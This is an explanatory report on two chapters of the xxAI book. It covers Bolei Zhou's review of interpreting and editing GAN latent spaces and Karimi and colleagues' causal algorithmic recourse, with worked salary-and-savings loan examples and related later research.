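# Two chapters of the xxAI volume: interpreting image generators and causal algorithmic recourse

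## The two chapters and the concepts they use

*xxAI - Beyond Explainable AI* (2022) is a collection of research papers on explainable artificial intelligence, a field that aims to make machine-learning models and their outputs understandable to people. Andreas Holzinger, Randy Goebel, Ruth Fong, Taesup Moon, Klaus-Robert Müller and Wojciech Samek edited the book, and Springer published it as an open-access volume. It grew out of a workshop held on 18 July 2020 at the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML). This report covers two of its seventeen papers. One is Bolei Zhou's review of ways to control an image generator. The other, by Amir-Hossein Karimi, Julius von Kügelgen, Bernhard Schölkopf and Isabel Valera, is about the advice that can be given to people who want to reverse an algorithm's decision about them.

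### The workshop and the origin of the chapters

The workshop's title was "XXAI: Extending Explainable AI Beyond Deep Models and Classifiers". A classifier assigns its input to one of a fixed set of categories, for example by labelling a photograph as a dog or predicting that a loan applicant will repay. Holzinger and colleagues recall in their editorial that much of the early research in explainable AI dealt with image classifiers. This research typically produced heatmaps, which mark the parts of an input image that most influenced the classifier's output.

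On ICML's *XXAI* page, the organisers also asked for work on other kinds of model, such as random forests and systems that learn by trial and error, and for explanations in forms other than heatmaps. They wanted "explaining beyond explaining" too, by which they meant using explanations to improve a model, verify it or gain insight from it.

Zhou's chapter departs from the older pattern by studying image generators. An image generator makes no decision to explain, so the task is to find out how its internal numbers correspond to things a person can see in the picture. When the book came out, Fraunhofer HHI (2022), the research institute where Samek heads the artificial intelligence department, listed generative models among the areas where researchers could now apply methods from classification. Karimi and his co-authors stay with classifiers but ask what a person should do after a decision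 rather than why the decision came out as it did. Their answer depends on cause and effect, and the editors had named causality among the things explainable AI still needed to incorporate.

Zhou, a computer scientist at the University of California, Los Angeles, is the sole author of his chapter, which is about ten pages long and had already been released as a preprint. *Interpreting Generative Adversarial Networks for Interactive Image Generation* (Zhou, 2021) sorts existing methods by whether they rely on labels and trained classifiers, the generator's own weights, or a text description from the user. It presents no new experiments. Much of the review covers methods Zhou developed with collaborators, including GAN Dissection, HiGAN and SeFa. StyleCLIP, his main example of editing by text, is the work of others. He also gave an invited talk on the same subject at the workshop. The talk's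 abstract, *Interpreting and Leveraging the Latent Semantics in Deep Generative Models* (Zhou, 2020), also covers the problem of finding the numbers that would generate a given real photograph.

The recourse chapter, *Towards Causal Algorithmic Recourse* (Karimi, von Kügelgen and colleagues, 2022), is nearly three times as long and combines two earlier papers. The older paper, *Algorithmic Recourse: from Counterfactual Explanations to Interventions* (Karimi, Schölkopf and Valera, 2020), supplies the central proposal, which is to choose actions using a causal model of the person's situation. It assumes that this model is fully known. The paper appeared in March 2021 in the proceedings of the ACM Conference on Fairness, Accountability, and Transparency.

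Von Kügelgen joined for the second paper, *Algorithmic recourse under imperfect causal knowledge* (Karimi, von Kügelgen and colleagues, 2020), which drops the assumption of full knowledge and works with probabilities instead. Karimi and his co-authors presented it at the workshop as a contributed talk. It appeared the same year at NeurIPS, another large machine-learning conference.

### From a random vector to an image

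A generative adversarial network (GAN) is a pair of neural networks trained against each other. The generator turns a list of random numbers into an image. The discriminator receives both real photographs and generated images, and scores how likely each one is to be real. Training adjusts the discriminator to separate the two kinds better, and adjusts the generator to produce images that score higher. After many rounds, the generated images can be hard to tell from photographs, and the generator can then be used without the discriminator to make images.

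The list of numbers that goes in is the latent vector, for which Zhou writes z. The space of all such lists is the latent space. With G for the trained generator, the whole process of making an image I fits on one line:

I = G(z)

A computer draws z at random and passes it through the network's layers in order, and the last layer outputs the pixels. In this basic form, G adds no further randomness, so the same z always gives the same image. All the variety in the output therefore comes from z, and any visible feature, such as a smile or the lighting of a room, must depend in some way on those numbers.

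Knowing this does not much help a user who wants to add a smile to a generated face. The user has a long row of numbers, perhaps beginning 0.31, −1.20, 0.07, with no labels because training did not attach any. The discriminator's score depended on how real the image looked, and a generator can score well with its numbers arranged in many different ways, most of which would mean nothing to a person. Changing the fortieth number may move the mouth a little, but it may also move the hair and the background.

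If the user keeps drawing new random inputs until a smiling face comes up, it will be somebody else's face. Similarly, in Zhou's other example, where the user wants to change the lighting in a bedroom, a new draw may well produce better light, but in a different bedroom.

The user needs a second vector whose image differs from G(z) only in the smile. A property that a person can name, such as the smile, is an attribute. A latent direction is a vector that one adds to z to change an attribute. If this also causes unwanted changes, the attributes are entangled. Most of the methods in Zhou's review are for finding good latent directions. To edit a photograph that did not come from the generator, the user must first find a z that reproduces it.

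### Decisions, counterfactual explanations and recourse

A user who has found the right direction can apply it directly, because they can set the numbers in z to any values. In the recourse chapter, the model's input describes a person's life, which takes them effort to change, if they can change it at all.

*A Survey of Algorithmic Recourse* (Karimi, Barthe and colleagues, 2022), a later work by three of the chapter's authors and a colleague, begins with a typical hypothetical case. A 28-year-old software engineer applies for a mortgage, and the bank turns them down based on a classifier's output. The classifier is a function h that takes the applicant's features, such as salary and savings, as a list x and returns a number between 0 and 1. In the survey's convention, the bank grants the loan if h(x) is at least 0.5 and refuses it otherwise. The function stays fixed, so the applicant can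 get a different decision only by reapplying with different features.

One common way to explain a refusal is a counterfactual explanation. This is the set of feature values most similar to the applicant's own that would have received the loan. With xF for the applicant's actual features (F for "factual"), finding it means solving a small optimisation problem:

minimise dist(x, xF) over all x for which h(x) ≥ 0.5

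The result might read, "With savings of this much and everything else as it is, you would have got the loan." This is useful because the applicant does not need to understand how h works internally, and an auditor can use the same method to check whether, for example, changing only the applicant's gender would change the decision.

The "nearest" alternative depends partly on the distance measure, dist, which somebody has to choose. The measure could be the number of features that differ, or the largest change in any single feature after all features are put on a common scale. A big rise in salary alone is closer to the applicant's present state than modest rises in both salary and savings under the first measure, but farther away under the second. Two lenders with the same classifier could therefore give the same applicant different explanations by using different measures. Researchers often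 also add a plausibility condition to exclude combinations of features that hardly any real person has.

Algorithmic recourse means the actions a person can take to reverse an unfavourable automated decision. It has to name steps, whereas a counterfactual explanation describes a state. Karimi, Schölkopf and Valera write that counterfactual explanations show people "where they need to get to, but not how to get there".

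The chapter builds on an earlier formulation by Ustun and colleagues, who replaced the distance with a cost, a chosen measure of the effort that an action demands of the person. An extra $5,000 in salary and an extra $5,000 in savings are equally distant in dollars, but for most people they are not equally hard to get. Ustun and colleagues also ruled out changes that nobody can make, such as becoming younger. They still read the actions directly from the difference between the two lists of features, however, and Karimi and his co-authors object to this because changing one feature can change another.

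### Salary, savings and the direction of causes

Two features are enough to see the problem. Let X₁ be a person's annual salary and X₂ their savings. People who earn more tend to put more aside, so salary affects savings. A causal graph records this as an arrow from each variable to those it directly affects, and here there is only one:

X₁ → X₂

The graph gives the direction of the effect but not its size. A structural causal model adds an equation for each variable, which computes it from its direct causes and an unobserved term. Karimi, Schölkopf and Valera use an example in which people save 30% of their salary, which gives

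X₁ := U₁

X₂ := 0.3 · X₁ + U₂

U₁ and U₂ stand for everything the bank has no record of. U₂ might include a cheap flat, an inheritance or last year's car repairs. The chapter assumes that U₁ and U₂ are independent, which amounts to assuming that no hidden factor drives both salary and savings. This is a strong assumption. For example, wealthy parents might help their child into a well-paid job and also put money into the child's account. Some of the link between salary and savings would then have nothing to do with people saving out of their pay.

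The sign := works as it does in a computer program, which calculates the right-hand side and stores the result on the left. In X₂ := 0.3 · X₁ + U₂, salary affects savings, but savings don't affect salary because they don't appear in the equation for salary. If the assignment were an ordinary equation, it could be rearranged as X₁ = (X₂ − U₂) / 0.3, and somebody who read this as cause and effect would conclude that putting $300 in the bank raises one's salary by $1,000.

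An intervention sets a variable to a chosen value from outside and lets the effects follow. It is written do(X = x). In the model, it replaces the equation for that variable with the chosen value and leaves the other equations unchanged. In the graph, it removes every arrow that points into the variable.

If someone who earns $40,000 moves to a job that pays $44,000, the intervention is do(X₁ = 44,000). The equation for savings still holds, so with U₂ unchanged their savings rise by 0.3 × 4,000, or $1,200. If the same person instead stays in the old job and a relative gives them $1,200, the intervention is on X₂. It removes the equation for savings and the arrow from salary, and the salary stays at $40,000. Savings end up the same in both cases, but salary rises only in the first. A person could also fix both values at once, which breaks the link between them. Treating the features as separate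 inputs that can each change without the others in effect assumes this last kind of intervention.

The bank can calculate the correlation between salary and savings from its own files, but it can't base its advice on that alone, because a correlation is the same in both directions. Suppose salaries have a standard deviation of $20,000 and U₂ has one of $6,000. The correlation between salary and savings is then about 0.71. A straight line fitted to predict savings from salary has a slope of 0.3, which happens to be the true causal effect. A line fitted to predict salary from savings has a slope of about 1.67, so customers with an extra $1,000 in savings earn about $1,670 more on average. The bank can use this second line to estimate a customer's unknown salary, but not to advise customers on how to raise their salaries, because saving more doesn't increase a person's salary.

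More customer records would not help the analyst determine the arrow's direction. If salary and U₂ both follow bell curves, a model with the arrow reversed, in which savings determine salary, fits the records exactly as well as the true one. The analyst has to get the direction from other knowledge, in this case from knowing what a salary is. Karimi and colleagues acknowledge this. Even when they don't assume the equations are known, they still assume that the causal graph is given or that an expert can draw it, because without it no causal conclusion follows from observational data.

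The arrow from salary to savings describes the applicant's finances, not the classifier h, which depends only on the numbers in the application. But because h takes both salary and savings as input, a raise affects the decision in two ways, directly as a higher salary and indirectly through the savings that follow from it, while a gift of money affects it only through savings.

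## Finding and using controls inside an image generator

Zhou describes three approaches to finding controls in a trained image generator, and each needs different resources. The supervised approach needs labels, usually from networks that already recognise objects or attributes. The unsupervised approach needs only the generator's weights and a person to look at the results. The embedding-guided approach needs a written description and a network that can compare text with images.

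### Searching with labels

Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2018), in *GAN Dissection*, looked for controls in the generator's inner layers. Each of these layers outputs a stack of small grids of numbers, which they call units. A typical layer in their study had 512. To find out what a unit corresponds to, they generated images and ran a segmentation network that labels each pixel as tree, sofa, window and so on. They then enlarged the unit's grid to the size of the image, marked the places where its values passed a threshold, and compared the marked region with the region of each object.

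They measure agreement by intersection over union, the area two regions share divided by the total area they cover. One unit in a generator of dining-room images scored 0.34 for tables, and the tables it matched differed in colour, material and viewpoint.

A score like this only means that the unit is active where there are tables. To test whether units produce an object, Bau and colleagues set a group of units to zero to see if the object disappeared, or to a high value at a chosen spot to see if it appeared. Switching off 20 units removed most of the people, curtains or windows from generated conference rooms, but tables and chairs only got smaller. Switching on door units added a door to a building, in a size and style that suited the building, but did not add one in the sky. Users can therefore only make changes that the later layers carry through to the image.

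In one experiment, the researchers repaired a generator by switching off 20 units that went with visible faults. They picked out these units in about ten minutes by looking at the ten images that activated each unit most. The repair lowered the Fréchet Inception Distance from 43.16 to 27.14, whereas switching off 20 random units left it at 43.17. This distance compares the statistics of generated and real images and is lower when the two are more alike. Human raters preferred the repaired image to the original 72.4% of the time, compared with 49.9% when random units were switched off. The test images were ones that strongly activated the faulty units, so the improvement applies to the generator's bad pictures and would be smaller across its whole output.

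HiGAN, the other supervised method that Zhou describes in detail, works on the latent vector. Yang, Shen and Zhou (2019), in *Semantic Hierarchy Emerges in Deep Generative Representations for Scene Synthesis*, sampled 500,000 latent vectors, generated an image from each, and used existing classifiers to score the images for attributes such as indoor lighting. For each attribute, they took the 2,000 vectors whose images scored highest and the 2,000 whose images scored lowest, and fitted a linear support vector machine to find a flat boundary between the two groups. The attribute's latent direction is the normal n, which is at right angles to this boundary.

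The fitting step always produces a boundary, even for an attribute that the generator cannot vary. For a generator of bedrooms, the least accurate boundary was the one for "railroad", and it still sorted its examples with 72.3% accuracy. Yang and colleagues therefore added a check. They drew K = 1,000 new latent vectors, moved each one along the normal, and scored the images again:

Δs = (1/K) · Σ max(F(G(z_k + λn)) − F(G(z_k)), 0)

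F is the classifier's score for the attribute, n has length 1, and λ is the size of the step, which they set to 2. (Zhou's chapter leaves λ out of this formula, which would make the step 1.)

Suppose there are three images, and their scores change by +0.4, −0.1 and +0.3. The formula replaces the negative change with zero, so it gives (0.4 + 0 + 0.3) / 3, or about 0.233, while the ordinary average is 0.2. The difference can be much larger. If a direction raises the score by 0.4 in half the images and lowers it by 0.4 in the other half, the formula gives 0.2, while the ordinary average is zero. The formula also gives 0.2 for a direction that raises the score by 0.2 in every image, although only this second direction is useful as a control.

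The formula also leaves out every attribute except the one F measures. A direction that turns on the lamps and replaces the bed can score as well as one that only turns on the lamps. Yang and colleagues looked for such side effects by scoring other attributes along the same direction, and found that changing the indoor lighting also changed the natural lighting.

Even so, the check was useful for ranking attributes. For bedrooms, it put "wood" and "indoor lighting" near the top and filtered out "enclosed area", which is true of nearly every bedroom.

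Yang and colleagues also tested where in the generator to apply a direction. They used StyleGAN, a type of GAN that feeds the latent information into every layer, so a user can edit some layers and leave the rest alone. They divided its 14 layers into four groups, edited 500 generated images at different groups, and asked 20 people which group was best for each kind of change. For room layout, 95% chose the first two layers. For objects, 90% chose the next four. For attributes such as lighting, 85% chose the six after that, and for colour scheme, 75% chose the last two. Choosing the right layers helps in practice, because changing the indoor lighting at all layers also changed the furniture, but changing it only at the attribute layers did not.

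### Searching the weights

For cats or anime faces, a user may have no suitable classifiers, and labelling thousands of images takes a long time. Shen and Zhou (2020), in *Closed-Form Factorization of Latent Semantics in GANs*, introduced a method called SeFa that needs neither labels nor sample images. It uses the first calculation that many generators perform on the latent vector, with a matrix of weights A and a fixed vector b:

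y = Az + b

If the user moves z by a distance α along a direction n, the result is

y′ = A(z + αn) + b = y + αAn

The added term αAn does not depend on z, so the same move changes y by the same amount for every starting image. If An is zero, the image does not change. SeFa looks for the directions n of length 1 that make An as long as possible, on the assumption that a large change in y will produce a large and meaningful change in the image.

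A small matrix is enough to see how this works:

A = [[2, 1], [1, 2]]

A step of length 1 along (1, 1)/√2 moves y by (3, 3)/√2, which has length 3. A step of the same length along (1, −1)/√2 moves y by a distance of 1. Other directions move it by distances in between, such as about 2.24 for (1, 0). The first two directions are the eigenvectors of AᵀA, meaning the vectors that this matrix scales without turning. Their eigenvalues are 9 and 1, the squares of the two distances.

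To find k directions, both the original paper and Zhou's chapter maximise the sum of ‖An_i‖² under the printed condition that each n_i has length 1. This condition alone allows all k directions to be the same. With the matrix above and k = 2, choosing (1, 1)/√2 twice gives 9 + 9 = 18, while choosing the two different eigenvectors gives 9 + 1 = 10. To get distinct directions, one must also require them to be orthogonal (at right angles to each other). Shen and Zhou do this in practice by taking the eigenvectors with the k largest eigenvalues. *OptGAN* (2022) points out that this is approximately principal component analysis (a standard way of finding the main directions of variation in data) applied to the weights.

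The calculation takes less than a second and produces a list of unnamed directions. A person still has to move along each direction and name it based on what changes in the image.

Shen and Zhou compared SeFa with InterFaceGAN, a supervised method that fits boundaries for facial attributes. They moved 2,000 generated faces along each direction and used a separately trained predictor to measure the average change in each attribute's score. The two methods were almost equal on head pose, at 0.51 for SeFa and 0.53 for InterFaceGAN. The table gives results for three attributes that tend to change together.

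| Direction | Method | Gender score | Age score | Glasses score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | InterFaceGAN | 0.59 | 0.20 | 0.08 |
| Gender | SeFa | 0.55 | 0.46 | 0.09 |
| Age | InterFaceGAN | 0.35 | 0.50 | 0.08 |
| Age | SeFa | −0.25 | 0.34 | 0.10 |
| Glasses | InterFaceGAN | 0.37 | 0.19 | 0.24 |
| Glasses | SeFa | 0.55 | 0.46 | 0.09 |

SeFa's rows for gender and glasses are identical, which suggests that one direction served for both. According to the paper's text, age and glasses shared a direction, but this does not match its table. Shen and Zhou concede that SeFa found no real direction for glasses, and explain that glasses are too small a variation for a method that looks for large ones. SeFa did find directions for several hairstyles, which are hard to describe with the yes-or-no labels that InterFaceGAN needs.

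### Searching with a sentence

Patashnik, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *StyleCLIP*, let the user describe the change in words. They relied on CLIP, a network trained on 400 million pairs of images and texts. CLIP turns an image or a text into a vector, and an image and a text that match get similar vectors. Given a starting image with latent vector w_s and a text t, such as "blonde", their basic method looks for a new latent vector w:

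minimise D_CLIP(G(w), t) + λ_L2 · ‖w − w_s‖₂ + λ_ID · L_ID(w)

The first term is the distance between the new image and the text, as measured by CLIP. With this term alone, the search could end at a picture of a different blonde person. The second term penalises moving far from the starting vector. The third uses a face-recognition network to compare the new face with the old one, and it grows as they look less like the same person. The user sets the weights of the second and third terms, λ_L2 and λ_ID. For an edit meant to turn one person into another, Patashnik and colleagues lowered λ_ID.

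This search took 98 seconds per edit on one graphics card. A faster version turns a text into a single direction used for all images. It compares the CLIP vector of a target, such as "a sports car", with that of a neutral description, such as "a car", and finds the internal values of StyleGAN that change images in a similar way. After about four hours of preparation, an edit took 72 milliseconds.

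All of this assumes that the user knows w_s. They have it if they generated the image, but for a real photograph they must search for it, because the generator only turns vectors into images. Researchers call this search GAN inversion. The second term of the objective is measured from w_s, so it can't be computed without that vector. SeFa also needs inversion for real photographs, because it adds its direction to the image's z.

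Patashnik and colleagues used an existing network called e4e for this step. The user then edits the generator's reconstruction, so if the reconstruction leaves out a scar or an earring, the edited picture will probably lack it too. Zhou lists more accurate inversion as a task for future work.

### Entanglement

The main failure of all these methods is entanglement. For example, the table shows that even with labels, InterFaceGAN's direction for glasses changed the gender score by 0.37 and the glasses score by only 0.24. The training data is part of the cause. Older people wear glasses more often in the photographs used to train face generators, and a boundary fitted to the generator's output can pick up this association.

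Shen, Gu, Tang and Zhou proposed a remedy in *Interpreting the Latent Space of GANs for Semantic Face Editing* (2019). Let n₁ be the direction for age and n₂ the direction for glasses, both of length 1. To change age without adding glasses, the user replaces n₁ with

n₁ − (n₁ᵀn₂) · n₂

This subtracts the part of the age direction that points along the glasses direction. For example, if the age direction n₁ is (0.8, 0.6) and the glasses direction n₂ is (1, 0), then n₁ᵀn₂ is 0.8 and the new direction is (0, 0.6). Moving along the new direction does not bring the face closer to the boundary for glasses.

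The subtraction weakens the control. After rescaling to length 1, the new direction is (0, 1), and a step along it goes only 0.6 times as far across the age boundary as a step of the same length along n₁. The user therefore has to move further to get the same amount of ageing, and Shen, Gu and their co-authors found that moving a vector far from the boundary can change the rest of the face. The more closely the two directions agree, the less remains after the subtraction, and nothing remains when they are identical, as SeFa's directions for gender and glasses appear to be.

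The projection also protects only attributes for which the user already has a direction, and it depends on the flat boundaries being accurate. It did not work reliably in W, the intermediate latent space that StyleGAN computes from z and that many later methods use.

Another remedy is to edit a different part of the generator. StyleGAN converts its latent vector into several thousand style channels, numbers that adjust the individual units of each layer. In *StyleSpace Analysis*, Wu, Lischinski and Shechtman (2020) found many channels that each control one attribute in a small part of the image. The fast version of StyleCLIP uses these channels and lets the user set a threshold for how relevant a channel must be to the text. With the text "grey hair", a high threshold changes only the hair, while a low one also adds wrinkles and alters the shape of the face. The wrinkles are a fault unless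 the user wanted the person to look old.

### Whether labels give the best edits

Zhou concludes that the supervised approach "can achieve the best image editing quality" when labels or classifiers are available. The comparison with SeFa partly supports this. Changing gender raised the age score by 0.20 with InterFaceGAN and by 0.46 with SeFa, but labels made hardly any difference for pose.

The evidence on text-guided editing is less favourable to the verdict. Patashnik and colleagues compared StyleCLIP's fast version with InterFaceGAN, StyleSpace and the unsupervised method GANSpace on edits to gender, grey hair and lipstick. They adjusted the edits to produce the same change in a classifier's score. InterFaceGAN's lipstick edit could noticeably change the person's identity, and GANSpace's edits affected skin colour and lighting. StyleCLIP and StyleSpace changed little besides the target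 attribute.

This comparison uses example images from StyleCLIP's own paper and covers only three attributes. It still gives reason to doubt that supervised methods are best in general, because StyleCLIP, which needs no attribute labels, did better than one supervised method and about as well as StyleSpace, which finds its channels with a classifier or a few example images. StyleCLIP and StyleSpace both edit style channels, so where a method edits may matter more than whether the user has labels. StyleCLIP also relies on human labelling, since people wrote the text that CLIP learned from.

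### Directions in diffusion models

Much of the newer research is on diffusion models, which start from random noise and remove it to produce an image, usually guided by a text prompt. Researchers look for directions in these networks' activations or in the vectors that represent the prompt. Many use a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites the activations as a sum of a few directions from a list of thousands.

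Newer methods still differ in whether they search with labels. *ELROND* (2026) generates several images from the same prompt, traces the differences between them back to one word of the prompt, and separates the result into directions without using labels. *CASL* (2026) argues that image representations are heavily entangled, so that a strong activation often reflects a mixture of related attributes, and it uses labels to match directions to named concepts.

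In *D-Scope*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) use text to search a sparse autoencoder's directions. For each direction, they collect the 64 image patches that activate it most and summarise them as one vector in a space shared by images and text. A request such as "red dress" then retrieves the direction whose patches match it best. Subtracting the vector for "dress" first often helps, much as StyleCLIP subtracts a neutral description. The model then generates the image again from the same prompt and noise, with the chosen direction added only in the region of the dress.

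Xu and colleagues tested this on 1,000 cases in three generators. They compared the retrieved directions with one calculated from the model's activations for the original image and an image of the desired result, which a user would not normally have. At best, a single retrieved direction achieved 86%, 78% and 86% of the calculated direction's improvement in the three generators. These figures are somewhat inflated because the researchers chose the most effective strength separately for each case.

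Applying the direction only inside the target region still changed the rest of the picture. In the generator SANA-Sprint, the setting with the largest improvement had a score of 0.166 for change outside the region, and the comparison direction had 0.147. A score of zero would mean no change. Subtracting the neutral description improved the match with the request in every setting, but did not consistently reduce the change outside the region.

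### Editing by written instruction

People can now often edit a picture without looking for directions. Models such as FLUX.1 Kontext, Qwen-Image-Edit, Nano Banana and GPT-Image take an image and an instruction, such as "make the hair curlier", and return an edited version. Because the photograph is an input to the model, the user does not have to find a latent vector for it first.

However, an instruction produces one result at one strength, and the user may want hair that is only slightly curlier. Researchers have added sliders to control the strength. In *Kontinuous Kontext* (2025), a small extra network converts a strength value into adjustments inside the editing model. *SliderEdit* (2025) uses an add-on that cancels an instruction when fully on and weakens it when partly on. *FlowSlider* (2026) provides a slider without further training.

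In *SliderEdit++*, Zarei, Nag and colleagues (2026) found that existing sliders often change the image abruptly. For example, hair might keep its colour over most of the slider's range before suddenly changing. In SliderEdit, they attribute this to training only on the two ends of the slider. Their version adds a penalty for middle settings whose output is not halfway between the outputs of the settings on either side.

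Sliders can interfere with each other as well, which is entanglement again. Zarei and colleagues measure how each slider changes the model's prediction and write these changes as δ_a and δ_b. During training, they add the penalty

|δ_a · δ_b| / (‖δ_a‖ ‖δ_b‖)

which is zero when the two changes are at right angles and 1 when they point along the same line. The projection from 2019 relies on the same geometry, but there the user corrects a latent direction after the generator has been trained.

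A benchmark of 285 edits measures how steadily and evenly an edit grows along the slider. SliderEdit++ scored 0.812 on it, compared with 0.685 for the best earlier method. Some of this gain comes from a different underlying model, since the original SliderEdit training scored 0.721 on the model SliderEdit++ uses. With several sliders at once, where the score also covers interference, SliderEdit++ scored 0.881, compared with 0.710 for SliderEdit.

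## Recommending an action when the causal model is known

Karimi and colleagues explain their proposal using the example of an applicant who earns $75,000 a year and has $25,000 in savings. The lender adds the salary to five times the savings and approves the loan if the total reaches $225,000. This applicant's total is 75,000 + 5 × 25,000 = $200,000, so the lender denies the loan.

Changing only one feature gives two counterfactual explanations: a salary of $100,000 with the same savings, or savings of $30,000 with the same salary. Both describe the lender's rule correctly, but the first overstates the raise the applicant needs. Under the earlier equation, savings = 0.3 × salary + U, each extra dollar of salary adds 1 + 5 × 0.3 = 2.5 dollars to the total, so a raise of $10,000 makes up the missing $25,000. This is a 13.3% raise (the chapter prints 14%), compared with 33.3% in the first counterfactual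 explanation.

A salary of $100,000 would be the right target for someone who spent the whole raise, because their savings would then stay at $25,000.

### Predicting the result for one person

To check that $85,000 is enough for this applicant, one computes a structural counterfactual, meaning the feature values a particular person would have after an intervention. The calculation has three steps.

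The first step, abduction, uses what the lender can observe to infer what it cannot. The model predicts savings of 0.3 × $75,000 = $22,500, but the applicant has $25,000, so U must be $2,500.

The second step, action, applies the intervention, so the equation for salary becomes salary := 85,000.

The third step, prediction, is to run the changed model with the value of U from the first step. Savings come to 0.3 × 85,000 + 2,500 = $28,000. The lender's total is then 85,000 + 5 × 28,000 = $225,000, which is exactly enough.

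Abduction makes the answer specific to the individual. An adviser who skipped it and predicted savings from salary alone would expect savings of $25,500 at the new salary. The total would then be $212,500, and the adviser would wrongly conclude that the raise was too small.

The chapter uses models in which the unobserved term is added to the rest of the equation, as U is here. This allows a shortcut, in which a feature's new value is its old value plus the change in what its equation predicts. For savings, that is 25,000 + (25,500 − 22,500) = $28,000. With more features, one works through the causal graph from causes to effects. The functions can be linear or nonlinear, but one has to know them.

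### Choosing the cheapest action

Once the result of any action is predictable, the remaining task is to choose among the actions that work. Karimi and his co-authors call their version of this problem recourse through minimal interventions:

minimise cost(a) over all actions a in F, subject to h(xSCF(a)) ≥ 0.5 and xSCF(a) in P

An action a is an intervention on one or more features, and xSCF(a) is the resulting structural counterfactual. F contains the actions that are possible for this person, and P contains the plausible combinations of features. The classifier h evaluates the features after the action has had all its effects, unlike in the formulation by Ustun and colleagues.

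The solution includes only the features to act on. Acting on them may also change features that nobody can change directly. The search can be long because it has to consider every set of features and the values to give them. Ten features that a person can act on make 1,024 possible sets, counting the empty one.

For the loan applicant, the main candidates are easy to compare.

| Action | Salary after | Savings after | Lender's total | Increase in dollars | Increase in per cent |
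|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add $5,000 to savings | $75,000 | $30,000 | $225,000 | $5,000 | 20% |
| Raise salary by $10,000 | $85,000 | $28,000 | $225,000 | $10,000 | 13.3% |
| Raise salary by $25,000 | $100,000 | $32,500 | $262,500 | $25,000 | 33.3% |

The applicant should add to their savings if cost is measured in dollars, but seek a raise if it is measured as the percentage change in the feature. Setting both features at once does not lower the total cost under either measure.

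The causal model changes the recommendation only when changes are measured in per cent. Counterfactual explanations also recommend increasing savings by $5,000 when changes are measured in dollars. They still recommend increasing savings when the measure is per cent, because the increase is 20% and the raise they would require is 33.3%.

### Two propositions about counterfactual advice

Proposition 1 in the chapter states when it is safe to follow a counterfactual explanation directly. Acting on the features that differ is guaranteed to produce the values in the explanation, whatever the causal model, only if those features have no effects on other features. If they do, the other features change too, and the person's values no longer match the explanation. The advice is therefore always safe when no feature affects any other.

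In the loan example, savings affect nothing else, so the advice to save $5,000 is safe. But the advice to earn $100,000 isn't guaranteed to work. It works here because the side effect of a higher salary helps the applicant, who overshoots by $37,500 as a result.

To be safe, a lender could recommend changing only features that don't affect other features, but then it could never tell an applicant that a better-paid job would help. The lender could instead tell people to hold everything else constant, but this takes extra effort that the original advice doesn't account for.

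Proposition 2 is that the minimal intervention never costs more than an action taken from a counterfactual explanation, provided that this action is possible and works. This is because the minimal intervention has the lowest cost of all possible actions that work, and the counterfactual action is one of them. In the table, the minimal intervention costs 13.3% and the lowest-cost counterfactual advice costs 20%.

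### An action that fails

Side effects can also work against the person. Karimi and colleagues describe a rice farm whose owners move their field uphill to improve the yield. If the temperature falls by 1°C for every 100 metres, the colder air may cancel the benefit.

*Causal Algorithmic Recourse* (Plečko, Wang and Bareinboim, 2026) gives the example of a lender that approves a cash loan if the applicant's income exceeds their spending by at least 1, in the model's abstract units. An applicant has an income of 1 and spending of 0.5, so the gap is 0.5. If income is the only thing they can change, the counterfactual explanation is that they need to raise it by 0.5.

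But people who earn more tend to spend more. Let spending rise by α for each extra unit of income. After a raise of δ, the gap is

(1 + δ) − (0.5 + αδ) = 0.5 + (1 − α)δ

For this to reach 1, δ must be at least 1/(2(1 − α)). With α = 0.6, the applicant needs a raise of 1.25, and the recommended 0.5 only widens the gap to 0.7. With α = 0.9, they need a raise of 5. If α is 1, every extra unit goes on spending and no raise is enough, and above 1 each raise makes matters worse. (The inequality printed in the paper has a wrong sign, but its solution is right.)

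The example also shows that the condition in Proposition 2 is too weak as the chapter's formula states it. The formula only requires the classifier to accept the feature values in the explanation, which is true of every counterfactual explanation. At α = 0.6, the advice to raise income by 0.5 meets this condition and costs less than the minimal intervention of 1.25, so the proposition would be false. It holds if the condition instead requires the classifier to accept the values that the person ends up with.

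### What counterfactual explanations are for

Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017) deliberately left causal models out of *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*. They proposed counterfactual explanations to help people understand a decision, give them grounds to contest it, and show them what they could change to get a different result in future.

For the first two aims, treating features as independent is often correct. Suppose the lender has recorded a salary of $57,000 instead of $75,000. Correcting the mistake changes the salary in the file but not the savings, because the applicant's real salary was $75,000 all along. Wachter and colleagues also argued that accurate causal models are hard to build and harder to explain to the public. In one of their tests, a network predicted the risk of diabetes from features such as age, body mass index and number of pregnancies.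 To build a causal model, a company would have had to work out how all of these features affect each other.

Another test used a network trained to score students from their grades, law school admission test results and race. For two of five students, the explanation changed the test result and also changed the student's race to "white". A student can't act on that, but it reveals that the network's scores depended on race.

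On the third aim, they conceded much of the point that Karimi and his co-authors later made. They wrote that unexpected dependencies between features "may undermine the utility of counterfactuals as guides for future behaviour". They suggested varying related features together, such as income and career. They also suggested that a company could promise by contract to give a person the result they wanted if the person met the terms of the explanation within a certain time. If its terms mentioned only income, such a promise would protect the applicant whose spending rises with income, because the lender would have to make the loan even though its own rule would refuse it.

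The chapter accepts counterfactual explanations for checking data and for testing a model's fairness and robustness. It prefers the term "contrastive" explanations, because the methods for finding them do not use causal reasoning. Its objection is to using them as advice, and the examples of salary and spending support that objection.

European law has so far focused more on contesting decisions. Wachter and colleagues argued in 2017 that the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, contained no binding right to an explanation. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the European Court of Justice considered the case of a woman in Austria who could not get a mobile phone contract costing €10 a month because of an automated credit assessment. The Court held that people in her position do have "a genuine right to an explanation" of how the system worked and of its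 result, and that giving them a complex formula is not enough.

The Court added that the Austrian court could find it sufficient to tell her to what extent different personal data would have changed the result. This is close to a counterfactual explanation, but the Court did not require it and left the Austrian court to decide what was sufficient in her case. The Court also held that the information is mainly meant to let people express their view and contest the decision. A company could therefore meet this standard with an explanation that would be poor advice for a new application.

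### Acceptance and improvement

Minimal interventions are meant to get the person accepted. König, Freiesleben and Grosse-Wentrup (2022), in *Improvement-Focused Causal Recourse (ICR)*, object that an action can do this without improving the outcome the model is meant to predict. In their example, a hospital uses a model to keep out visitors who probably have Covid. A visitor with a cough could take cough drops, and the hospital might then let them in, but they would be just as infectious. A causal model of the features alone does not prevent this advice, because cough drops do reduce coughing, so the causal model has to include the infection as well.

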